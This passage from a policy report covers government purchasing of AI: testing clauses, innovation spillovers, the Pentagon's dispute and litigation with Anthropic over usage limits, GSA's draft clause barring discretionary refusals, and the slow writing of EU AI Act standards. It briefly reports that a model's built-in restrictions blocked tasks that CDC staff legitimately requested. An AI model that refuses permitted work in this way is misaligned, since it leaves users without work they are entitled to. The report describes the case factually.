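OMB's testing rules are the most useful part of M-25-22 for other governments to copy. An agency that runs its own evaluation must choose test data that the supplier can't see and that resembles what the system will handle in real use. The supplier must give the agency enough access and time to run the tests. If the supplier runs the tests instead, it must report them in enough detail for someone else to check. The contract can't stop an agency from sharing the results internally.

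A test also has to be large enough. If a chatbot answers a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen questions correctly, the margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

When two scores, such as those for English and Spanish, come from separate sets of questions, the margin for the gap between them is about 1.4 times as wide as the margin for a single score. These are the margins for a chatbot that answers about 90% of questions correctly:

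| Questions in each language | Margin on one score | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 8.3 points |
| 400 | 2.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |

With only 100 questions in each language, the city couldn't distinguish a chatbot that is five points worse in Spanish from one that is equally good in both.

Agencies need to keep testing an AI system after it first passes, because suppliers update their models and people change how they use them. OMB suggests evaluations every three or six months. It encourages agencies to require that each new version meet the performance standard before release, and that the supplier restore the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies should also consider requiring notice of new AI features, which would help with the unwanted additions cities complained about.

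Many suppliers gave cities no performance results once a system was in use. One city that used AI to detect gunshots had to invent its own measures. Some employees welcomed this work because it let them decide what mattered, while others thought the supplier should do it. Johnson and colleagues favour giving the work to government staff, who know better what residents need. A small city could sensibly compromise by writing the test questions and checking the marking itself, and having the supplier pay for the rest.

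Complaints and appeals are a poor substitute for testing. Many people in Michigan learned of the fraud findings against them only after the 30-day appeal deadline, so few appeals would have made MiDAS look more reliable than it was. A 2016 state audit found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported. If examiners had reviewed 200 randomly chosen accusations each month, the agency would have had a fair estimate of the error rate within weeks, including among people who never replied.

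### Renewing or ending the contract

Kim and Kesari want shorter contracts and a rule of "no test, no renewal". The buyer should decide in advance what results would make it stop using the system, as OMB also recommends. It should also plan how to get its data back in a usable form. Otherwise the system can become too embedded to remove. More than eight years after Michigan turned off automatic fraud findings, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) still blamed its ageing system and dependence on its supplier for slowing necessary changes.

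Suppliers may charge more for short contracts because they have less time to recover their investment. A buyer could offer a one-year contract with four optional one-year extensions, each of which depends on passing the test. The supplier would still have a chance at five years of income.

Ending a project can also teach other buyers something, but only if officials record the lessons. In January 2023 the Department of Veterans Affairs retired SoKAT, a system that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, after finding that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Officials recorded no lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

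FEMA staff likewise noticed that their damage-assessment model had difficulty distinguishing types of home, and expected it to do worse in regions that its training images didn't cover. They told the supplier but kept no record for colleagues, and FEMA later retained the supplier for another 12 months.

GAO examined purchases by four agencies and found that none collected such lessons systematically, because their policies didn't require it. OMB had told agencies to share what they learned through a GSA website, but staff had little to put there. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to do so by July 2026. A one-page record written when each contract ends would be enough to start with, listing the requirements that worked, those the supplier disputed and the test results.

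### Rewriting a weak clause

A city might put this sentence in its chatbot contract:

> The chatbot shall be accurate and shall serve all residents fairly.

The supplier could sign this clause without changing anything, because it doesn't define accuracy or fairness and sets no consequences for breaching it. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that buyers rarely turn ethical principles into explicit requirements. The version below does so for accuracy and fairness.

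> 1. Before launch and every three months afterwards, the City will test the chatbot on 500 real enquiries in English and 500 in Spanish, after removing personal details. The City will translate each enquiry, so that the chatbot answers 1,000 questions in each language. The City will use new enquiries each time and will not show them to the Supplier before the test.
> 2. City benefits advisers will mark each answer as right or wrong under the benefit rules in force that day. The Supplier may see the marked answers and has five working days to dispute any of them. A senior adviser will decide disputes.
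> 3. The chatbot passes if at least 90% of its answers in each language are right and its Spanish score is no more than three percentage points below its English score.
> 4. The Supplier will not release a new version to the public until that version passes.
> 5. If the chatbot in use fails, the Supplier will restore the last version that passed within two working days, if that version still passes under current rules. Otherwise the Supplier will switch the chatbot off and direct users to a City adviser.
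> 6. The City owes no fee for any day on which the chatbot is off under this clause. If the chatbot fails two quarterly tests in a row, the City may end the contract without penalty.

The city needs new questions each time because the chatbot's supplier may be able to read the old ones after a test. A chatbot that is right exactly 90% of the time would fail about half the tests in either language by chance, so the supplier has to aim for higher accuracy. At 92%, it would fail in a given language only about once in 100 tests. If an adviser takes a minute to mark each answer, marking a full test will take about 33 hours, and the city should budget for that time before it signs the contract.

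## Using government demand to change what companies build

Studies of Chinese surveillance contracts, Californian green buildings and US Air Force research awards show that government demand can change what companies offer to other customers. Careful purchasing doesn't always have this effect. A city that tests its benefits chatbot carefully can get a good one without improving the chatbots that other cities buy. In the most forceful attempt to use government demand in AI so far, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its models. Anthropic has so far kept the limits, and the Pentagon shut it out.

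### How one purchase can affect other customers

A government can guarantee demand for a product that companies hesitate to develop because they don't know who will buy it. The classic case is the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip. Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented it at the end of the 1950s, and the first large orders came from the Air Force, for the Minuteman II missile, and from NASA, for the Apollo spacecraft. Both would pay high prices for chips that were small, light and reliable. Manufacturers learned to make the chips more cheaply, and by the end of the 1960s private customers were buying most of them. Computer makers would probably have wanted the chips eventually, so the government's orders may mainly have sped up their development. The government was also almost the only buyer at first, which it has never been for today's AI models.

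A company that processes government data under a contract may also train better algorithms on it and reuse them in its commercial products.

Some requirements spread because they are too expensive to meet for one customer only. A supplier motivated by money will change its product for everyone if

extra cost of a separate version > extra cost of changing the main product + profit lost from customers who dislike the change

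Suppose a city wants a chatbot with better Spanish. Maintaining a separate version for the city would cost the supplier $400,000 a year, while giving every customer the improvement would cost $50,000. No customer objects to better Spanish, so the supplier improves it for everyone. If the city instead wants the chatbot to refuse all legal questions, and making that change for everyone would drive away customers worth $2 million a year in profit, the supplier will build the city its own version. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. This is at least one important exception to the Brookings suggestion that vendors rarely keep separate standards for public and private customers.

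Finally, a government can exclude a supplier that refuses its terms. The supplier loses more business if the government also stops other companies from using the product in their government work.

### Surveillance contracts and commercial software in China

The best evidence on shared data comes from Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) linked these companies to their contracts with public security agencies and to the government's register of software products. It used a machine-learning model to sort the products into commercial and government software.

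Some contracts gave companies access to far more video than others. Beraja and colleagues called a contract "data-rich" if the agency was in a prefecture with more high-resolution surveillance cameras than the median, and "data-scarce" if the prefecture had fewer. They compared how much the companies' software output rose after each type of contract. Every company compared had won a security contract, so the difference is unlikely to come from the prestige or political connections that any such contract brings.

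Companies with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than companies with data-scarce ones. Output of government software also rose.

That second result matters because a contract can also hold commercial work back. In the simple model behind the study, the effect of extra government data on commercial software has several parts:

total effect = direct benefit of the data + benefit of other reusable tools and skills − staff and equipment diverted to government work

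Government data can also replace private data the company would have used, which reduces the total effect further. These losses could make the total effect negative, but here the benefits were larger. Companies also released more software for storing and transmitting data after winning data-rich contracts, so they had learned to handle large datasets. Allowing for this learning barely changed the main estimate, which suggests that the data and the algorithms trained on it explain most of the effect.

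The two groups followed similar trends before they won their contracts, which makes a causal reading more plausible. But the number of cameras is only a proxy for the data a company received, and a count of products doesn't measure how good they were. The study also compares one kind of contract with another, so it can't show what would have happened without contracts.

More commercial software is not necessarily a good outcome, either. In an earlier version of their paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI may distort innovation and infringe on civil liberties. If a government pays for facial recognition and supplies images of faces to train it, companies will develop more facial recognition. OMB's restriction on training commercial models with government data has largely closed this channel in the United States. That protects privacy, but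 it also makes US contracts less likely to have the effect seen in China.

### Green buildings in Californian cities

Government demand can also help a market settle on a common standard. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to be green but did not require this of private developers. It compared these cities with others of similar size, population and environmental preferences that had no such rule, and measured how many private projects adopted LEED, a voluntary rating scheme for green buildings.

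LEED spread faster among private developers in the cities with rules, and more local architects and contractors qualified as LEED professionals. Both effects also appeared in neighbouring cities that had no rule of their own, when those cities were compared with their own matched group.

Of the three explanations Simcoe and Toffel considered, the evidence best fits a deadlock in which developers were waiting for qualified professionals and professionals were waiting for enough work to justify qualifying. The city's buildings guaranteed some work, so more people qualified, and private developers could then hire them. If the rules had worked by making people more aware of LEED, the effect should have been stronger in cities with greener residents, and it wasn't. If they had worked by making existing suppliers cheaper, the effect should have been largest in small cities with little competition,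 but it was, if anything, larger in big ones.

AI testing could have the same problem. An independent testing firm won't train staff to check chatbots in Spanish if nobody pays for those checks, and suppliers can't buy checks that no firm offers. If several cities required the same test, testing firms could have enough work to start offering it, and private customers could then use it too.

But Simcoe and Toffel advise caution about settings where the government buys only a small share, the buyer gets few direct benefits or the standard is already mature. They cite a figure that US governments account for 26% of spending on maintenance and repair construction. Green buildings can also save energy and attract higher rents. Governments buy a much smaller share of AI, and a private company gains little from a safeguard that mainly protects other people.

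A purchasing rule with a pass mark can also discourage suppliers from exceeding it. If every city sets the mark at 90%, a supplier that might have reached 95% has less reason to try. Publishing each supplier's score would restore some of the incentive.

### Letting companies propose the product

A government that wants something new can describe the product or invite ideas. From 2018, the US Air Force did both in a research programme for small businesses. Its "conventional" competitions specified what it wanted, while its "open" ones let companies suggest technologies that might be useful.

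In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of new technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but made companies more likely to stay dependent on the programme. In an earlier draft, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2022) explain that they compared companies that narrowly won a competition with companies that narrowly lost it. These companies should be much alike, so later differences between them probably come from the award.

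Howell and colleagues found evidence that openness itself improved the results of open competitions, beyond the effect of attracting newer companies. A funder therefore can't get the whole benefit by inviting start-ups to compete for a tightly specified product.

The lesson applies to technology that doesn't exist yet, such as better ways to detect errors in AI systems. A city that already knows what result it needs should still specify it. Openness also reduces the government's control over direction, because companies tend to propose what they can sell elsewhere. That helps ideas spread but doesn't help with safeguards that have no commercial buyers.

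### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

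Anthropic had already loosened its usual terms for the military. The revised terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what military users asked the model. The Pentagon granted the company Top Secret clearance while the limits were in force.

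In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

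Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The label would imply that Claude was a danger to the military, while using the Act would imply that it was essential. Anthropic refused on February 26.

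The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying they were "very close".

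OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, signed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

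### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts on March 9. The California court temporarily blocked the measures before it. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation under the other law. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts as a result but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

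The two courts then reached opposite conclusions, partly because the two laws define the risk differently.

| | California district court, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252, which Congress passed after concerns about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Source of the risk** | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
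| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| **Notice to Anthropic** | Should have come before the penalty | Could come afterwards, and the delay did no harm |
| **Result** | Set aside this designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Left the other designation in force, by 2 votes to 1 |

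In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a military operation. Once the military has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it or switch it off. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

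Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the appeals court answered these points. The majority considered later models as well as the installed one, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also accepted that a clean break was more practical than checking every way each major contractor used Claude.

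The Pentagon's supporters make a reasonable point about reliability. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Michael cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation that press reports connected to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Still, a commander could fairly prefer a supplier that never questions how its system is used.

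That is a good reason to buy from another company, which Amodei had offered to help the military do, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security threat. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but so are its replacements. The majority's better argument is that Anthropic deliberately builds restrictions into its models, some of which had blocked tasks that government users requested, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. But in one such case, described in the California ruling, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

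Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was aimed at deliberate deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label. CCIA, a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, shares this worry. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling could let the government use a defence against foreign spying to coerce contractors.

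On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

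### The draft clause for civilian agencies

GSA proposed similar terms for the contracts it negotiates for other agencies. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft GSA clause from March, would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies, and would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms from the supplier.

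GSA narrowed the clause in June, so the March draft is a better guide to what the government wanted than to what suppliers must accept. The draft is still worth reading because it would have removed some safeguards and added others.

| Removes or limits the supplier's safeguards | Adds safeguards for the government |
|---|---|
| Bars refusals based on the supplier's own policies | Bars training on government data for other customers |
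| Overrides the supplier's terms of use | Requires reports of security incidents within 72 hours |
| | Requires notice within seven days of changes that materially weaken safety guardrails |
| | Lets the government run its own tests at any time |

The ban on refusals did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights, yet a model may refuse a request because of how the developer trained it. The supplier would probably have had to remove any separate filters but could have left the trained behaviour unchanged. A buyer that wants a particular behaviour should specify the tasks the system must perform and test it on them, instead of banning refusals in general.

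The draft would also have affected companies that never signed a contract with GSA. A reseller would have been responsible for the compliance of the developer whose model it offered, so it would have needed matching terms from that developer. Suppliers would have been allowed to use only American AI systems, including their components. Such terms can extend a requirement through the supply chain, although a developer with few government customers could stop selling through resellers.

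Other terms would have kept improvements from spreading. Only the government could have used anything a supplier developed specifically for it, including a customised model. If an agency paid for a more accurate way to read benefit forms, the supplier could not have offered it to a state or a hospital without permission. The rule makes sense for a classified system, but for ordinary services, a government that wants better products on the market should let suppliers reuse improvements that reveal no government data.

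### Requiring "unbiased" models

The same draft required suppliers to make commercial efforts to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and it must be politically neutral. The principles come from a 2025 executive order, and OMB tells agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to write them into contracts for large language models.

Few buyers would object to a truthful and neutral model, but neutrality is hard to measure. The draft's only example of an "ideological dogma" to avoid was diversity, equity and inclusion, which makes the principle look less neutral than it sounds. The government could have tested models with its own secret questions. Secrecy makes a test harder to cheat, as with the city's chatbot, but suppliers also need to know what counts as a wrong answer. Otherwise, officials could fail a model for giving answers they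 disagree with.

The penalty makes vagueness more serious. Under the draft, if an agency ended a contract because the supplier had broken these principles, the supplier would have had to pay reasonable costs of removing the system, a charge the draft did not set for security failures. A cautious company might therefore make its models avoid certain subjects, which would not make them more truthful.

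This requirement could affect ordinary users more easily than the Pentagon's. A company can cheaply write a separate contract for the military, but training and testing versions of a model with different political behaviour may be expensive. Whether the company sells everyone the same version will depend on what its other customers want. The requirement would be fairer if the government published the scoring rules and a sample of questions, and had reviewers with different political views mark the answers without knowing which model produced them.

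### Near-free offers

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for $1. Such offers save public money and let staff try the tools, but they weaken several ways government demand can influence a product. A $1 sale doesn't finance development. The supplier also loses almost no revenue if it refuses a new term, so the agency's leverage depends on the supplier's hopes of future sales, publicity or influence. Like other cheap tools, the product may also escape the usual purchasing checks.

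The agency can lose bargaining power once staff depend on the tool. If 10,000 employees use a free assistant every day and the supplier later charges $200 a year for each, the agency must find $2 million a year or retrain everyone. The agency should settle the later price, the testing terms and the right to remove its data before it accepts the discount.

Agencies can sometimes leave a supplier quickly, however. Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days of the president's order in February 2026, some within hours. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into more of its systems, allowed 180 days for the change. An agency can stay able to switch by using a second supplier for some of the work and checking occasionally that staff can make the move.

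### When buying becomes regulation

Any customer can decide what to buy, and a government has a duty to spend public money on things that suit its needs. On this view, "all lawful uses" is an ordinary contract term, and a company that dislikes it can sell to somebody else. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

The argument is weaker when refusing costs the company much more than the sale. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic gave evidence that restoring all the measures the California court had blocked would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's yearly value, and the government did not rebut it. A company facing such a loss has little more freedom to refuse than it would under a law, but no legislature has voted on the requirement. Most of the extra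 pressure came from the threat to Anthropic's business with other customers, which the California ruling blocked.

A contract term can also work like regulation if every public buyer adopts it. Hegseth's January order covered all Pentagon contracts for AI services, and GSA's draft could have brought a similar rule to civilian agencies. Common terms increase buyers' leverage, but if a requirement is bad, companies have no other government buyer to turn to. Before adopting a term government-wide, officials should publish it for comment, as GSA did, and explain why each agency needs it.

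An individual buyer can avoid most of these problems by asking only for what its own use requires and by penalizing a supplier that refuses only with the loss of that contract. A hospital may insist that a diagnostic model work equally well for men and women, but it has no good reason to punish the developer for selling a different version to a research laboratory.

Purchase terms are also an unreliable way to protect the public from the government. Anthropic's limits on surveillance applied only while the Pentagon was willing to accept them, and "all lawful uses" leaves the matter to existing law. A lasting limit on how the government uses AI requires a statute, because changing the supplier or the contract won't fix a law that doesn't cover what AI makes possible.

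## Getting a technical standard written

Committees of experts write most of the technical standards that contracts and laws rely on. Outsiders can join these committees or comment on their drafts, but the work is slow. The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and the first one appeared in October 2026, a year and a half after the original deadline. By then the EU had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

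### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC, which published ISO/IEC 42001, are federations of national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. Their joint committee on AI is SC 42. CEN and CENELEC have a similar structure at the European level, where JTC 21 writes the AI standards. Standards go through much the same stages in both systems.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can do |
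|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members decide whether to start the work, which in Europe may follow a request from the Commission | Ask a national body to propose or oppose it |
| Drafting | A working group of experts writes the text and deals with comments | Join through a national body |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments for about three months and vote on the draft | Send comments |
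| Formal vote | Members accept or reject the final text | Try to influence the national vote |
| Publication | The standards body issues the text and later revises it | Propose changes for the next edition |

An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. At the enquiry stage, two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Before that vote, committees try to settle disputes by consensus, which means no important group still firmly opposes the text on a substantial point. Nobody has a formal veto, but a determined group can hold up a draft for months.

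Countries can ignore an ISO standard, but members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt every European standard and withdraw any national one that conflicts with it. European committees can adopt an ISO standard unchanged, which saves a lot of drafting. That approach didn't work for ISO/IEC 42001, partly because the European Commission found "foundational differences" between the standard's idea of risk and the AI Act's. ISO usually defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, so a company might focus on the chance of being sued, while the Act is concerned with harm to the people who might sue.

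A published harmonised standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only if the Commission approves it. An annex then shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

### How NIST wrote its framework

Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, at the request of Congress and without a committee vote. They invited ideas in July 2021, published a concept paper and two full drafts, held public workshops and released the final version in January 2023. More than 240 organisations sent about 400 sets of comments.

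NIST's process took about 18 months and was open at every stage. Anyone could read the drafts online for free, whereas JTC 21's working documents are confidential. A company that disliked a passage could object, but NIST decided whether to change it.

NIST also had an easier job. Under its framework, organisations measure their risks but decide for themselves how much risk to accept. JTC 21 has to write requirements that will help determine whether a company may sell its product, so companies have more reason to fight over each sentence. A government can also order its own agency to rewrite a framework after an election, but it can't order changes to a standard that many countries' standards bodies control.

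### Where a non-technologist can enter

Most people join through a national *mirror committee*, which follows the work of a European or international committee, nominates experts to it and decides how the country will vote. The European Commission (2025) says that anyone interested can register with a national body and ask to take part, which also gives them access to documents the public can't see. Some national bodies charge a fee. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is a free way to find out which drafts are coming.

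People can comment in a public enquiry without joining a standards body or committee. The national bodies run the enquiries, and JTC 21 has asked them to send it only high-quality comments that reflect a national consensus. A commenter should therefore name the clause, explain the problem and offer replacement wording. For example, a draft might say that staff who use a system to assess benefit claims must receive "understandable" instructions. A benefits adviser who doesn't know how the model works could still propose that the developer try the instructions on 20 caseworkers and rewrite any step that more than two get wrong.

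The EU also gives regular grants to four organisations to represent groups that could not otherwise afford to take part in writing standards. The amounts below are yearly averages and cover all their work on standards, including AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
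| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the group on inclusiveness |

Other groups take part without this regular support, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies. The European Commission acknowledges that the funded organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of attending and a shortage of people who understand standards. Individual experts may be able to get money from StandICT.eu, whose next call for applications will focus on AI and harmonised standards.

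### The standards the AI Act was waiting for

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and gave them until April 2025. The EU did not publish the final AI Act until July 2024, so for the first 14 months JTC 21 was writing standards for a law whose text could still change.

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and in June the Commission issued an amended request. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new deadline as August 2025, but a presentation about JTC 21's work in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives August 2026. The committee missed both dates.

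The presentation gives three reasons: the difficulty of writing the first standards of their kind, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. The last reason is a difficulty for anyone who wants wider participation. Newcomers are often the people standards committees usually lack, but somebody has to teach them the procedure as the deadline approaches.

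In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC decided on measures meant to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls these measures "exceptional". A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the texts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry approved a draft, there would be no formal vote, and any comments would be held for the next edition.

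This last change makes the enquiry much less useful to outsiders. Normally, the committee revises a draft in response to comments, and members then vote on the revised draft. Under the emergency rules, a consumer group that finds a serious gap can either persuade enough countries to reject the whole draft or wait for the second edition. By then, companies will have built their procedures around the first. The measures also weaken consensus, because experts who lost an argument in the small group have fewer chances to reopen it.

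CEN-CENELEC replies that it had to balance speed against inclusiveness, that it consulted the funded organisations and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The case for speed was strong, because even a perfect standard doesn't help a company that has to comply before the standard is published. But the boards could have kept a short formal vote for any draft that drew serious objections. People who want to influence these standards are better off joining during drafting than waiting for the enquiry.

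Despite the measures, only one of the standards was finished by late October 2026. This was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that the AI Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC were preparing the public enquiry on its draft, prEN 18286, when they announced the measures. On October 19, the Commission announced that it had listed the standard in the official journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The other standards, including those on accuracy, datasets and human oversight, were still in development, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

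EN 18286 is a management-system standard. It may have come first because companies can probably agree on procedures more easily than on a pass mark.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on June 29. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, six days before companies would have had to comply.

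| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards and national governments' delay in setting up enforcement authorities as reasons for the new dates. Faster standards alone might therefore not have kept the original date. The amendment also tightened the Act in places, for example by banning AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

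The sixteen-month postponement will also let more systems qualify for an exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in the summer of 2027 could stay on the market for years without meeting requirements that legislators had expected to apply in 2026.

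The new dates are fixed, which was a sensible choice. If the rules had started only when the standards were ready, any company that wanted to avoid the rules would have had a reason to slow down the committee. But fixed dates remove that reason only if companies believe the dates will hold, and the EU has now moved them once because standards were missing.

The Commission could make the dates more believable by preparing a substitute for the standards. The AI Act lets it write "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had no plans to do so but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. The July regulation now requires it to have support for companies in place in good time. If a draft standard still hasn't gone to public enquiry by early 2027,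 the Commission should start writing a common specification to replace it.

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations for *European AI Standards* (2025) and heard concerns that the standards would come too late to put into practice and that small firms lacked the staff to follow the committees. Those who will have to pay for compliance have an obvious reason to ask for a delay, but the concern about timing was justified, since none of the standards was finished by August 2026.

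### Do commercial stakes slow agreement?

*Standard Setting Committees* (2012), by Timothy Simcoe, tested this at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical rules. Between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from a mostly academic network to a commercial one, the task force took longer and longer to finish its standards.

Growing complexity could have caused the same slowdown. To separate the two explanations, Simcoe compared the standards with a second kind of document that the task force publishes. These documents go through a similar process but don't become standards, so a company gains less by winning an argument over one. Greater commercial participation was associated with longer delays for the standards but not for the other documents. This suggests that the slowdown came partly from companies fighting over who would profit,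 and not only from harder technical problems.

The result makes it plausible that commercial stakes have slowed JTC 21, but Internet standards let products work together, so most companies wanted a standard even while they argued over whose design would win. A company facing the AI Act may prefer a standard that costs little to meet, or none at all. JTC 21 also had to follow an unfinished law and train many newcomers, which would have slowed even a committee with no companies on it. Comparing its drafts could help show whether commercial stakes matter. If they do, drafts that set limits on products should take longer than drafts about procedures. The early arrival of EN 18286 fits that pattern, but one standard is not much evidence.

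### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 draws its members from more than 20 countries, but outsiders can't find out whom they work for. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that a few large companies dominated the committee. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

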